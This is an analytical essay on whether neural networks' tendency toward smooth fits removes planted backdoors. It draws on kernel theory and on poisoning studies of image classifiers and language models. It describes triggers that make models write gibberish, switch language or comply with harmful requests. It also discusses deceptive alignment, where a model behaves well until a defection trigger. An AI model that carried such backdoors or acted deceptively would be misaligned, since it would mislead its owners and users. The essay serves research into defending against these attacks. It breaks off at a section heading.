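# Whether smooth generalisation in neural networks removes planted backdoors

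## Planted backdoors and the argument that smoothness removes them

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Without the signal the model behaves normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect a backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers and large language models, often by adding altered examples to the training data.

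Intuitively, a planted backdoor should not survive training, because neural networks tend to fit their data smoothly and a smooth fit should average away a narrow exception. Whether it does depends on what "smooth" means and on several unstated steps in the argument.

### Two backdoors and the terms for them

Suppose a network sorts small photographs into trucks and deer. An attacker stamps a small patch into the lower right corner of some truck photographs, labels them "deer" and adds them to the training set. If the attack works, the trained network still tells ordinary trucks from deer, but it labels a truck with the patch in its corner "deer". This example combines two published experiments. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) used trucks and deer from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Its trigger was either a pattern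 of faint vertical stripes or a three-by-three-pixel checkered patch at a random place in the image. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) instead overwrote the lower right pixels of its images with a small pattern.

Language models can be backdoored in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and mixed a few hundred altered documents into the training text. Each document began normally and turned into nonsense after a certain phrase. The trained models wrote gibberish when the prompt contained that phrase and coherent text otherwise. In further experiments, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

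The patch and the phrase are *triggers*, which are patterns, phrases or features that activate a backdoor. A *poisoned example* is a training example that the attacker has altered to teach the backdoor, usually by adding the trigger to an input and giving it the attacker's chosen label. The *poison fraction* is the share of the training set that is poisoned, and it varies widely between experiments. Grosse and colleagues poisoned 15% of the training data in some runs and about 250 of more than 50,000 images (about 0.5%) in others. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

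Two numbers describe the result. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that receive the attacker's label. It leaves out inputs that already belong to the attacker's class, because labelling a patched deer "deer" is correct and gives no evidence of a backdoor. Hayase and Oh measured a success rate of 5.5% for the striped trigger with no poison at all, because a network trained without poison also mistakes some trucks for deer. With 100 ordinary poisoned images, the rate was 79.1%.

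A successful attack scores high on both measures, which is what makes backdoors hard to notice. Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a spam filter. An attacker takes typical spam, adds an invisible pixel or a special character to each message, and labels the messages "not spam". The filter goes on working for everybody else's mail, and any new spam with the same mark passes through. Their formal definition has two parts. Let *h*\*(*x*) be the true label of an input *x*. A trigger is a function "patch" that leaves the true label alone, so that *h*\*(patch(*x*)) = *h*\*(*x*): a truck with a sticker on it is still a truck. The attack on a target label *t* succeeds if the learned classifier *ĥ* satisfies

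Pr[ *ĥ*(patch(*x*)) = *t* ] ≥ 1 − ε

for inputs *x* whose true label is not *t*, where ε is a small error that the attacker tolerates. Manoj and Blum also require that some available classifier fit the whole training set, poisoned examples included, without a single error. The owner who checks the training error and the error on fresh clean data can then find both low, and learns nothing about the backdoor from either.

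### Fitting every training label

Learning theory usually treats training examples as independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, the *training distribution*. A model *generalises* if it also predicts well on new draws from that distribution. For the truck-and-deer network, these are more ordinary photographs. Photographs with an attacker's patch in the corner almost never appear in the clean distribution, so good generalisation is very little evidence of how the network classifies them.

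Modern networks often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and they can fit every training label exactly, including wrong ones. Grosse and colleagues give this flexibility as the reason a mislabelled, triggered image need not hurt accuracy on clean ones. Statisticians long regarded an exact fit to noisy data as a mistake. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) revisit a classical warning, the Runge phenomenon, in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*. For certain smooth curves, the polynomial of degree *n* through *n* + 1 equally spaced points on the curve has a largest error between the points that grows without limit as *n* grows, even though the polynomial still passes through every point.

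Exact fits do not always go wrong like this. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes experiments with kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with every training example using a similarity score called a kernel. The experimenters randomised up to 80% of the labels and had the machines fit all the labels exactly. On new data with the same noise, the error stayed close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

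Infinitely many functions pass through a given set of training points, so the points alone do not determine which one a training procedure will produce. A procedure's tendency to produce some of these functions rather than others, without any explicit penalty, is its *implicit bias*. The argument that smoothness removes backdoors depends on the claim that this bias favours smooth functions.

### The five premises

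Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A trained network is close to the smoothest function that fits its data.
2. A smooth function does not change its answer because of a small trigger.
3. Clean examples overrule the few poisoned ones near them.
4. On unfamiliar inputs the network continues the pattern of the clean data.
5. Real networks resemble the theory in these respects.

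If all of them hold, the network still classifies a truck with a patch in its corner as a truck, so the backdoor doesn't work.

The first premise has the best pedigree. Belkin formulates a principle of "maximum smoothness": among the functions that fit the data perfectly, select the smoothest. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) presents the same choice as a form of Occam's razor, with the smoothest function in the role of the simplest explanation. For kernel machines the principle is a theorem. Every kernel comes with its own measure of a function's complexity, a norm ‖*f*‖, and the machine that fits all the labels *y*ᵢ at the points *x*ᵢ is the solution of

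minimise ‖*f*‖ subject to *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i*.

Belkin is more careful about neural networks. He writes that no conclusive recipe for the best choice exists yet, and proposes that some appropriate notion of smoothness plays a key part. The constraint in the formula also covers every training point, including poisoned ones, so the smoothest function that fits the data also fits the poisoned examples.

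Premise 2 is true by definition if smoothness means that a network's output changes by at most *L* times the size of any change in its input. Suppose such a network outputs +1 for a clear deer and −1 for a clear truck, with the boundary at zero. A trigger of size *s* then shifts the output by at most *Ls*, so it cannot move a clear truck across the boundary unless *s* is at least 1/*L*. Whether this rules out a small trigger depends on *L* and on how size is measured. A three-by-three patch covers only nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image but may change each of them completely, whereas faint stripes slightly alter pixels across the whole picture. A person might call both triggers small. A small norm in the formula above also does not guarantee a small *L* here.

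The third premise is probably the most widespread of the five. Souly and colleagues describe earlier work on poisoning that assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, attacks become less practical as training sets grow, and the additional clean text might dilute the poison. Hayase and Oh write of a "false sense of safety" in systems that rely on a large number of honest contributors to keep the corrupted share small. Some mathematics supports this intuition. Belkin considers a simplex, the *d*-dimensional analogue of a triangle, with correct labels at all its corners except one, and fills in the interior by linear interpolation. The wrong label spoils the prediction only in a region around its own corner, which takes up 1/2^*d* of the volume, or less than a thousandth in ten dimensions. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes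 a similar common intuition about large models, in which the fitted curve spikes at each noisy training point and stays close to the truth everywhere else.

These two intuitions are different. Dilution in the strong sense means that the clean labels outweigh the poisoned ones, so the network doesn't fit the poisoned ones. This can't happen in a network that fits every label. In the simplex, the wrong label remains and affects only a small region around it. However small that region is, the owner is protected only if new triggered inputs fall outside it, and the attacker has every reason to make the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that will later carry the trigger.

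Premise 4 concerns inputs unlike anything in the clean data, and it has less published support. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an essay for alignment researchers, raises the possibility that networks extrapolate in the "simplest" way and discusses what simplicity would have to mean. Program length is a poor candidate, because a very short program can compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones), yet parity is hard for neural networks to learn. Wein and Wojtowytsch cite a result closer to the premise, that certain solutions for overparametrised models approach the minimum-norm fit, even outside the region the data cover, as the number of labelled points grows without limit. This would identify the function we get, but not whether that function treats a patched truck as a truck. Also, once the training set contains poisoned examples, patched trucks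 are no longer wholly unlike the training data.

The last premise is that the other four apply to networks in practice. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies backdoors with a form of kernel regression that he calls "an exact model of wide neural networks". The equivalence holds in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Hayase and Oh, who also work with kernels, point out that a finite network's kernel changes during training, so a theorem about the limit may not describe the networks that people use.

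### Who holds the argument

The five premises combine common intuitions and have no single author. The nearest published claim seems to come from Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), who conjecture in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that a backdoored network sits in a sharper minimum of the training loss than a clean one, and that moving it to a smoother minimum removes the backdoor. In one of their tests, further training of the last layer on clean images cut the attack success rate from 100% to under 2%, but also lowered clean accuracy by between four and five percentage points. The network had already learned the backdoor before this treatment, however, and the conjecture concerns how smoothly the loss changes with the network's weights, while the premises above concern how smoothly the network's answer changes with the input. Granziol does work with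 the input, and claims that an explicit penalty on the loss's sensitivity to it weakens backdoors. Both methods add smoothness deliberately, and neither claim implies that ordinary training removes backdoors by itself.

Grosse and colleagues dispute an older hypothesis that the decision surface is less smooth around triggered images than around clean ones, and their measurements indicate the opposite. The hypothesis is one reading of some researchers' suggestion that backdoors open "shortcuts" between classes. On this reading, a triggered image still lies close to its original class, so a patched truck labelled "deer" would be surrounded by trucks. If backdoors were like this, a preference for smooth functions should work against them.

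### Why the question matters

Grosse and colleagues describe three common situations that let an attacker plant a backdoor. The model's owner may outsource the training, download a model that someone else has trained, or collect data from untrusted sources. Language models are especially exposed to the third risk because much of their training text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. If the smoothness argument is right, developers are protected without taking any special measures, and adding clean data should strengthen that protection. A developer who relies on the argument when it is wrong is exposed without knowing it, because measuring accuracy on clean inputs doesn't reveal the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters,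 even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that clean data simply dilutes the poison, although we can't tell from the document counts alone which premise of the smoothness argument fails.

Backdoors also interest researchers who worry about models that nobody has tampered with. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training objective and performs well on it unless it sees clues that it has left training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, treats this as a special kind of backdoor. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the robustly aligned model, which behaves well everywhere, to the original model before the attack, and the deceptively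 aligned model to the backdoored one. The clue that training is over, which ARC calls a defection trigger, corresponds to the patch in the corner.

In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2024) explains that the comparison is appealing because current training methods are good at improving average behaviour on the training distribution but give little assurance about the worst case. A model that misbehaves when given a secret password and a model that waits until deployment to misbehave would both look fine on average.

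ARC acknowledges that the comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment is loose. A backdoor has an attacker, whereas deceptive alignment would arise through ordinary training, so ARC has to treat the training process itself as the adversary. ARC's theorems also assume a randomly chosen trigger, while a defection trigger would depend on the model's own careful reasoning. The difference matters for the smoothness argument because a deceptive model may behave well on every training example, in which case there are no poisoned examples for clean ones to overrule. Premise 3 then does not apply, and the argument depends on premises 1 and 4, which concern which function training selects and how that function extends beyond the data. A preference for simple or regular functions would not obviously favour the honest model. ARC worries that many such preferences might favour the deceptive one,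 since a strategy of reasoning from goals to actions may be deeper and more general than the alternatives.

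## What a very wide network computes after training

Premise 1 is that a trained network is close to the smoothest function that fits its data. There is no known formula for the function an ordinary network learns, but there is an exact one for extremely wide networks. It is the same formula used in kernel regression, an older and simpler method.

### Predicting from similar examples

Kernel regression is one of the kernel machines described earlier, which predict from similarities to the training examples. A common choice for the kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) is exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/2ℓ²), which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ determines how far apart they can be and still count as similar. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, with one weight αᵢ for each of the *n* training examples:

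*f*(*x*) = α₁*k*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + αₙ*k*(*x*, *x*ₙ)

An exact fit requires *f*(*x*ⱼ) = *y*ⱼ at every training point, which gives *n* equations for the *n* weights. Let *K* be the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs. The equations are then *K*α = *y*, so α = *K*⁻¹*y* and

*f*(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *y*,

where *k*(*x*, *X*) is the row of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. The inverse exists as long as *K* is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero.

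In a small example, three training points A, B and C each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.9 to the other two. A and B have the label +1, and C, the exception, has −1. Solving the equations gives weights of 6.79 for A and B and −13.21 for C. These large weights nearly cancel, adding up to only 0.36, but they reproduce all three labels exactly. A new input with similarity 0.9 to all three points gets a prediction of 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.32, which has the same sign as the majority label.

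### From a network to a kernel

In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that gradient descent on a very wide network amounts to kernel regression with a particular kernel.

The first is to linearise the network. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be its output when its parameters are θ, and let θ₀ be their random starting values. If the parameters move only a little, then

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + φ(*x*) · (θ − θ₀), with φ(*x*) = ∇_θ *f*(*x*; θ₀).

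The vector φ(*x*) has one entry per parameter, and each entry measures how strongly that parameter affects the output at *x*. The approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can still be a very curved function of the input.

Next, follow gradient descent on the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)². In the limit of very small steps, the parameters move at the rate −Σᵢ φ(*x*ᵢ)(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ), if we absorb the learning rate into the unit of time. The output at any input *x*, whether or not it is in the training set, therefore changes at the rate

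d*f*(*x*)/d*t* = −Σᵢ φ(*x*) · φ(*x*ᵢ) (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ).

The product φ(*x*) · φ(*x*′) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the same parameter changes move the outputs at both inputs in the same direction. Correcting an error on one training example therefore also shifts the output at every input that has a large kernel value with that example.

The last step is to solve this equation. On the training points, the errors at time *t* are e^(−*Kt*) times the errors at the start, so they shrink to zero if *K* is positive definite. At a new input, the accumulated changes give

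*f*(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *y* + [ *f*₀(*x*) − *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *f*₀(*X*) ]

at the end of training. The first term is kernel regression. The bracket is what remains of *f*₀, the random function that the network computed before training. Jacot and colleagues point out that this remainder vanishes at the training points, and that in the infinite-width limit it averages to zero over random starts. A single trained network still carries it everywhere else.

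Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give two simple ways to remove the effect of the network's initial output *f*₀. One is to subtract the initial output from the network's output throughout training, and the other is to start with pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel exactly. Either method makes *f*₀ zero everywhere and leaves only the first term. Otherwise, the trained network equals *f*₀ plus the kernel regression fit to the shifted labels *y* − *f*₀(*X*). The rest of this section assumes *f*₀ = 0.

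All of this describes the linearised network. The real network's kernel depends on its current parameters, so it could change during training. Jacot and colleagues' central theorem proves that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit the kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting parameters, not on their particular random values. In their experiments with four-layer networks, the kernel of a network 500 neurons wide had visibly grown after 200 training steps, while at a width of 10,000 it had hardly changed.

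Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, explain that a network can learn while its kernel stays fixed because it has so many weights. Each weight moves by a vanishingly small amount, but their combined effect on the output does not disappear. They also proved that, as width grows, the gap between the network and its linearised version shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, throughout training. The proof assumes squared loss, a positive definite limiting kernel and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of that kernel on the training set.

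### The fit of least norm

Among functions that fit the training data, kernel regression finds the one with the smallest RKHS norm, named after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the kernel's space of functions. For a weighted sum of similarities, the squared norm is ‖*f*‖² = αᵀ*K*α. To prove that no other fit has a smaller norm, let *g* be the kernel regression solution and let *f* be any other function with a finite norm that fits the data. Their difference *h* = *f* − *g* is zero at every training point. In this function space, the inner product of *h* with *k*(·, *x*ᵢ) equals *h*(*x*ᵢ), which is zero, and *g* is a weighted sum of these kernel functions, so *h* is at right angles to *g*. By Pythagoras, ‖*f*‖² = ‖*g*‖² + ‖*h*‖², which is larger than ‖*g*‖² unless *h* is zero.

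For the NTK, the norm is also the shortest distance that the parameters of the linearised network must travel from θ₀ to produce the function. Gradient descent from a zero start finds this shortest displacement because every update is a combination of the vectors φ(*x*ᵢ), so the parameters never move in directions that leave the training outputs unchanged.

Premise 1 is therefore a theorem for infinitely wide networks if training uses squared loss, starts from zero output and runs to the end, and if "smoothest" means "least NTK norm". A function with the least NTK norm may not be what a person would call smooth. Fitting every label can also require a much larger norm. In the three-point example, the squared norm of the fit is 26.8 with C labelled −1, about 25 times the 1.07 it would be if C had the label +1 like its neighbours. Kernel regression still fits C exactly, because no function of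 smaller norm satisfies all three equations.

Ridge regression relaxes those equations by minimising Σᵢ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² + σ‖*f*‖², where σ sets the strength of the penalty. Its solution is *k*(*x*, *X*)(*K* + σ*I*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The fit may now miss a label if missing it lowers the norm enough. As σ goes to zero, the solution returns to the exact fit. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to ridge regression, without an explicit penalty.

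### Coarse patterns first, fine ones later

Early stopping and ridge both act on the eigenvectors of *K*. An eigenvector is a pattern of values on the training points that multiplication by *K* only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Any set of labels is a sum of such patterns. Since the errors shrink as e^(−*Kt*), the part of the error along each eigenvector shrinks as e^(−λ*t*), independently of the others. By time *t* the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of that component of the labels. A ridge of strength σ keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ) of it. Both fractions are close to 1 for large eigenvalues and close to 0 for small ones.

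In the three-point example, the pattern (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 2.8. Every pattern that sums to zero, and so expresses only differences between the points, has eigenvalue 0.1. The labels split into these two kinds of pattern as

(1, 1, −1) = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) + (⅔, ⅔, −4⁄3).

The network learns the common part 28 times as fast as the differences. At the start, the labels of A and B each push the output at C up with a strength of 0.9, and C's own label pushes it down with a strength of 1, so the output at C first moves in the wrong direction. It peaks at about 0.20 at *t* = 0.7, when the error at A and B has fallen from 1 to about 0.67 and the error at C has grown from 1 to about 1.20. The upward and downward pushes on C are then equal. After that, the downward push is stronger, and the output at C falls, crossing zero at about *t* = 2.9.

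| Training | Output at A and B (label +1) | Output at C (label −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at *t* = 2 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Stop at *t* = 10 | 0.75 | −0.51 |
| Stop at *t* = 50 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| Ridge, σ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Ridge, σ = 0.01 | 0.94 | −0.88 |
| Exact fit | 1 | −1 |

A network that stops training at *t* = 2 gives C the same class as its neighbours instead of its own label. A ridge with σ above 0.35 has the same effect. That threshold is close to 1/2.9, which is consistent with the remark in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) that ridge strength is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training steps. Training to zero error without a ridge always learns the exception.

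How long the exception stays unlearned depends on the kernel. If each pair of the three points had a similarity of 0.5, the initial pushes on C would cancel (0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0), and its output would never rise above zero. An exception is "fine" only if it is very similar, under the kernel, to examples with a different label. Whether a poisoned example meets this condition depends on the trigger.

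The tendency to learn coarse patterns first is called *spectral bias*. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that training splits along the eigenfunctions of the NTK in this way, and showed that slowly varying patterns are easier to learn for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the result to new inputs, for deep networks in the kernel regime with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers.

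On real data the eigenvalues can be very unequal. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, using a network 10,000 neurons wide. The largest was 0.0457 and corresponded to a nearly constant pattern. The next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the network learns the pattern with the second-largest eigenvalue about 42 times more slowly than the nearly constant one.

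Spectral bias also appears in networks that need not satisfy the theory's assumptions. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network, 256 neurons wide, to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. It learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times as large. They also added wave-shaped noise to the training labels for two classes of MNIST digits. When the noise had a high frequency, the error on correctly labelled validation images dipped early in training, when the network had learned the true classes but not yet the noise, and then rose again.

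This is the best experimental support in this literature for the idea that a smooth fit can leave out planted errors, but the result depends on stopping training in time. The wave slightly changes the labels of all the images, so learning it raises the validation error and gives the owner a reason to stop, whereas learning a backdoor gives no such signal.

Two further findings complicate the picture of networks as smooth fitters. Rahaman and colleagues report that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated surface within the input space, so a pattern that looks fine-grained to an observer may be easier for the network to learn than it appears. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, confirmed that modern image classifiers show spectral bias. They also found that changes to training that raise test accuracy on CIFAR-10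 tend to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class.

### Where the kernel description breaks down

The formula applies in the *kernel regime*, where the parameters move so little during training that φ(*x*) stays almost constant. Outside this regime, the network changes its internal representation, which is called *feature learning*, and no fixed kernel describes the result.

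Width alone does not decide between the two. Chizat and colleagues, who call the kernel regime "lazy training", trace it to the scale of the model. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the gradients φ have had time to change. For squared loss, they show that this happens when

‖*f*₀ − *y*‖ · ‖D²*f*‖ / ‖D*f*‖² ≪ 1,

where D*f* and D²*f* are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, taken at the start. Multiplying the output of a zero-start network by a large factor α divides this ratio by α, so almost any model can be made lazy, whatever its width. Conversely, a two-layer network of *m* neurons becomes lazy as it grows if its output carries a factor of 1/√*m*, but with a factor of 1/*m* the neurons go on moving however many there are.

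Researchers disagree about how many practical networks are in the kernel regime. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network (an image classifier with connections that skip layers) with 1,024 channels per layer on the whole of CIFAR-10, and its outputs stayed close to those of its linearised version. They concluded that a "surprising number" of realistic networks may operate this way. However, they used squared loss, and in other experiments the agreement worsened as the dataset grew relative to the width. Chizat and colleagues compared accuracy on the same dataset and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A standard VGG-11 network, widened eightfold, classified 89.7% of test images correctly, compared with 61.7% for its linearised version. For a widened residual network, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. The two results are compatible, because a network can be wide enough to behave linearly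 without being useful in practice. But the smoothness argument has to apply to the networks that people use, and the accuracy gap suggests that those networks rely on feature learning.

The linearised networks in that comparison also failed to fit their training data, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% training accuracy. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest. The formula is then still correct that training converges to an exact fit, but getting there would take far longer than any practical training run. A network deep in the kernel regime might therefore fail to learn an exception because training ended first, but it would also fail to learn many ordinary labels.

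The choice of loss matters most at the end of training. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network's outputs grow and reaches zero only at infinity. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that under this loss the kernel of a fully connected or residual network eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit, however wide the network is. If the kernel stayed close to that limit, the parameters would have to grow without bound, but they would also have to remain close to their starting values, which is impossible. The theorem concerns unlimited training time at a fixed width. Over a fixed training time, a wide enough network can still stay close to the kernel description, so the result mainly undermines the formula for training that runs to the end.

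Depth counteracts the tendency of width to keep a network's kernel fixed during training. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell aeroplanes from frogs. They measured how far the kernel rotated between the start and end of training, ignoring changes in its overall size. The rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to width. This happened even with a form of initialisation where the starting kernel hardly varied between random draws, so a kernel that is predictable at the start can still change during training. When the ratio was small, the kernels of convolutional networks also rotated considerably more than those of plain fully connected ones. The study covers one family of networks and one task with two classes, and the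 paper describes the work as preliminary.

Less is known about transformers, the networks behind large language models. Transformers use attention, which lets each part of the input draw on the others. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) compares trained networks with their NTK predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap shrank steadily with width for a two-layer network, but not for one with a simplified form of attention added. The title's stronger claim rests on a theorem that puts the necessary width above 10²⁴ for MNIST. The proof appears to bound the error from above, which would show that such a width is sufficient, but a much smaller one might also do. The measured gap is better evidence than the theorem, but it comes from an unusual architecture whose simplified attention mixes all the training examples together,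 unlike attention in a language model.

Networks outside the kernel regime may still resemble kernel regression late in training. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) describes earlier work that found two phases, with the kernel evolving in the first and changing very little in the second. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports the same pattern in a transformer for images. Its kernel changed sharply in the first 50 of 800 passes through the data and looked stable after about 200, though the measurement tracked only ten training points. If the pattern is general, the formula above would apply to the second phase, with the learned kernel in place of the initial one and the partly trained network in place of *f*₀. The network would then fit the remaining labels with a least-norm correction, but the kernel's measure of similarity would come from the training data, which an attacker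 can influence.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is not always in the kernel regime, even though fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a short way. They bring it closer to that regime by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance from the original parameters. Their upper bound on this distance grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to 1/λ when the penalty is added. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse at its new task. In the kernel regime, distance in parameter space is the RKHS norm, so the penalty is also a ridge penalty, and a model fine-tuned with it need not fit every training label.

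## Four things that smooth can mean

Premise 2 is that a small trigger does not change a smooth function's answer. "Smooth" has at least four meanings in research on neural networks. The theorem about very wide networks uses one meaning and the arithmetic that makes premise 2 true uses another, and a function can be smooth in one sense but not the other. A simple linear function can be smooth in all four senses and still carry a backdoor.

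### Norm, slope, frequency and flatness

The theorem about wide networks concerns the RKHS norm, ‖*f*‖ = √(αᵀ*K*α). This norm depends on the kernel, so the same function can have a small norm under one kernel and a large or infinite norm under another.

Premise 2 is about slope. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest *L* for which

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If *f* is differentiable, *L* is the greatest length that the input gradient ∇ₓ*f*(*x*) reaches anywhere. The gradient at a single input describes only the immediate surroundings of that input.

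Another measure splits the function into waves. When the inputs lie on a sphere, the waves are polynomials *Y*ₖⱼ known as spherical harmonics, and

*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ₖⱼ *Y*ₖⱼ(*x*).

The degree *k* corresponds to frequency, so the function has low frequency if its high-degree terms contribute little to the total Σ *a*ₖⱼ².

Flatness describes the training loss ℒ as a function of the parameters, whereas the other measures all describe the output as a function of the input. Around a minimum θ,

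ℒ(θ + δ) ≈ ℒ(θ) + ½ δᵀ*H*δ,

where *H* is the table of second derivatives. The minimum is flat if the largest eigenvalue of *H* is small, because then no small change of the parameters raises the loss by much. Karim and colleagues' conjecture that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima uses this sense of the word.

Simple examples show that these measures can disagree. The function 10 sin(*x*) has a low frequency and a slope of up to 10, while 0.001 sin(100*x*) has a hundred times the frequency and a slope of at most 0.1. Flatness can differ even between networks that compute the same function. A network with two parameters that computes *f*(*x*) = *abx*, trained on the single example *x* = 1, *y* = 1 with the loss ½(*ab* − 1)², has a minimum wherever *ab* = 1. The largest eigenvalue of *H* at each minimum is *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for *a* = *b* = 1 and about 100 for *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1.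 The second minimum is therefore about 50 times as sharp as the first, although both networks give the same output for every input, triggered or not.

### How steep a function of small norm can be

The disagreement between norm and slope matters most here, because kernel regression keeps the norm small and premise 2 needs a small slope. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, worked out how the two are related for networks with the ReLU activation, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They start from a general inequality,

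|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ‖*f*‖ · ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*′)‖,

where Φ(*x*) is the vector of features that the kernel assigns to *x*, so that *k*(*x*, *x*′) = Φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*′). If Φ had a Lipschitz constant, a small norm would guarantee a small slope. They proved that the feature map of the two-layer ReLU NTK has none, and that its function space contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

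The kernel's formula shows how this happens. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ to each other, it is

*k* = 2 cos θ (1 − θ/π) + (sin θ)/π,

and the squared distance between their features is 4 − 2*k*, which is close to 2θ/π when θ is small. The distance between features therefore shrinks only like the square root of the distance between inputs. If two inputs are 0.01 apart, a function of norm 1 can differ by up to 0.081 between them, or 8 times the distance. At 0.0001 apart, it can differ by up to 0.0080, or 80 times the distance.

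A small norm still restricts very small triggers. To move the output from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.01, a function needs a norm of at least 2/0.081, or about 25. Over a distance of 1, the required norm is only 1.4. Premise 2 therefore holds for the NTK norm in a weaker form. The norm sets a minimum size for the trigger, but for very small triggers this minimum is lower than the one a Lipschitz constant of the same value would set.

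The steepness comes from training the first layer. A ReLU neuron switches abruptly between on and off, and the gradients of its incoming weights switch with it. Bietti and Mairal note that the feature map has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if only the last layer is trained. The map is also Lipschitz when the activation is smooth, with a constant of about 1.75 for the soft-plus function, a rounded version of ReLU. For convolutional ReLU networks, they proved a similar square-root bound on how far an image's features move under small deformations, such as slight shifts and rotations.

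The norm and frequency senses of smoothness match more closely. On the sphere in *p* dimensions, the squared norm is Σ *a*ₖⱼ²/μₖ, where the nonzero eigenvalues μₖ fall off like *k*^(−*p*), so high-frequency components add heavily to the norm. They add even more when only the last layer is trained, because the eigenvalues then fall off at least as fast as *k*^(−*p*−2). That kernel is smoother but approximates rough functions less well.

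All these guarantees apply to the infinite-width limit. Bietti and Mairal point out that neither a finite-width network nor its linearised version belongs to the kernel's function space. The finite-width network may therefore be less stable than the bounds imply, especially away from the training data.

### A backdoor along an unused direction

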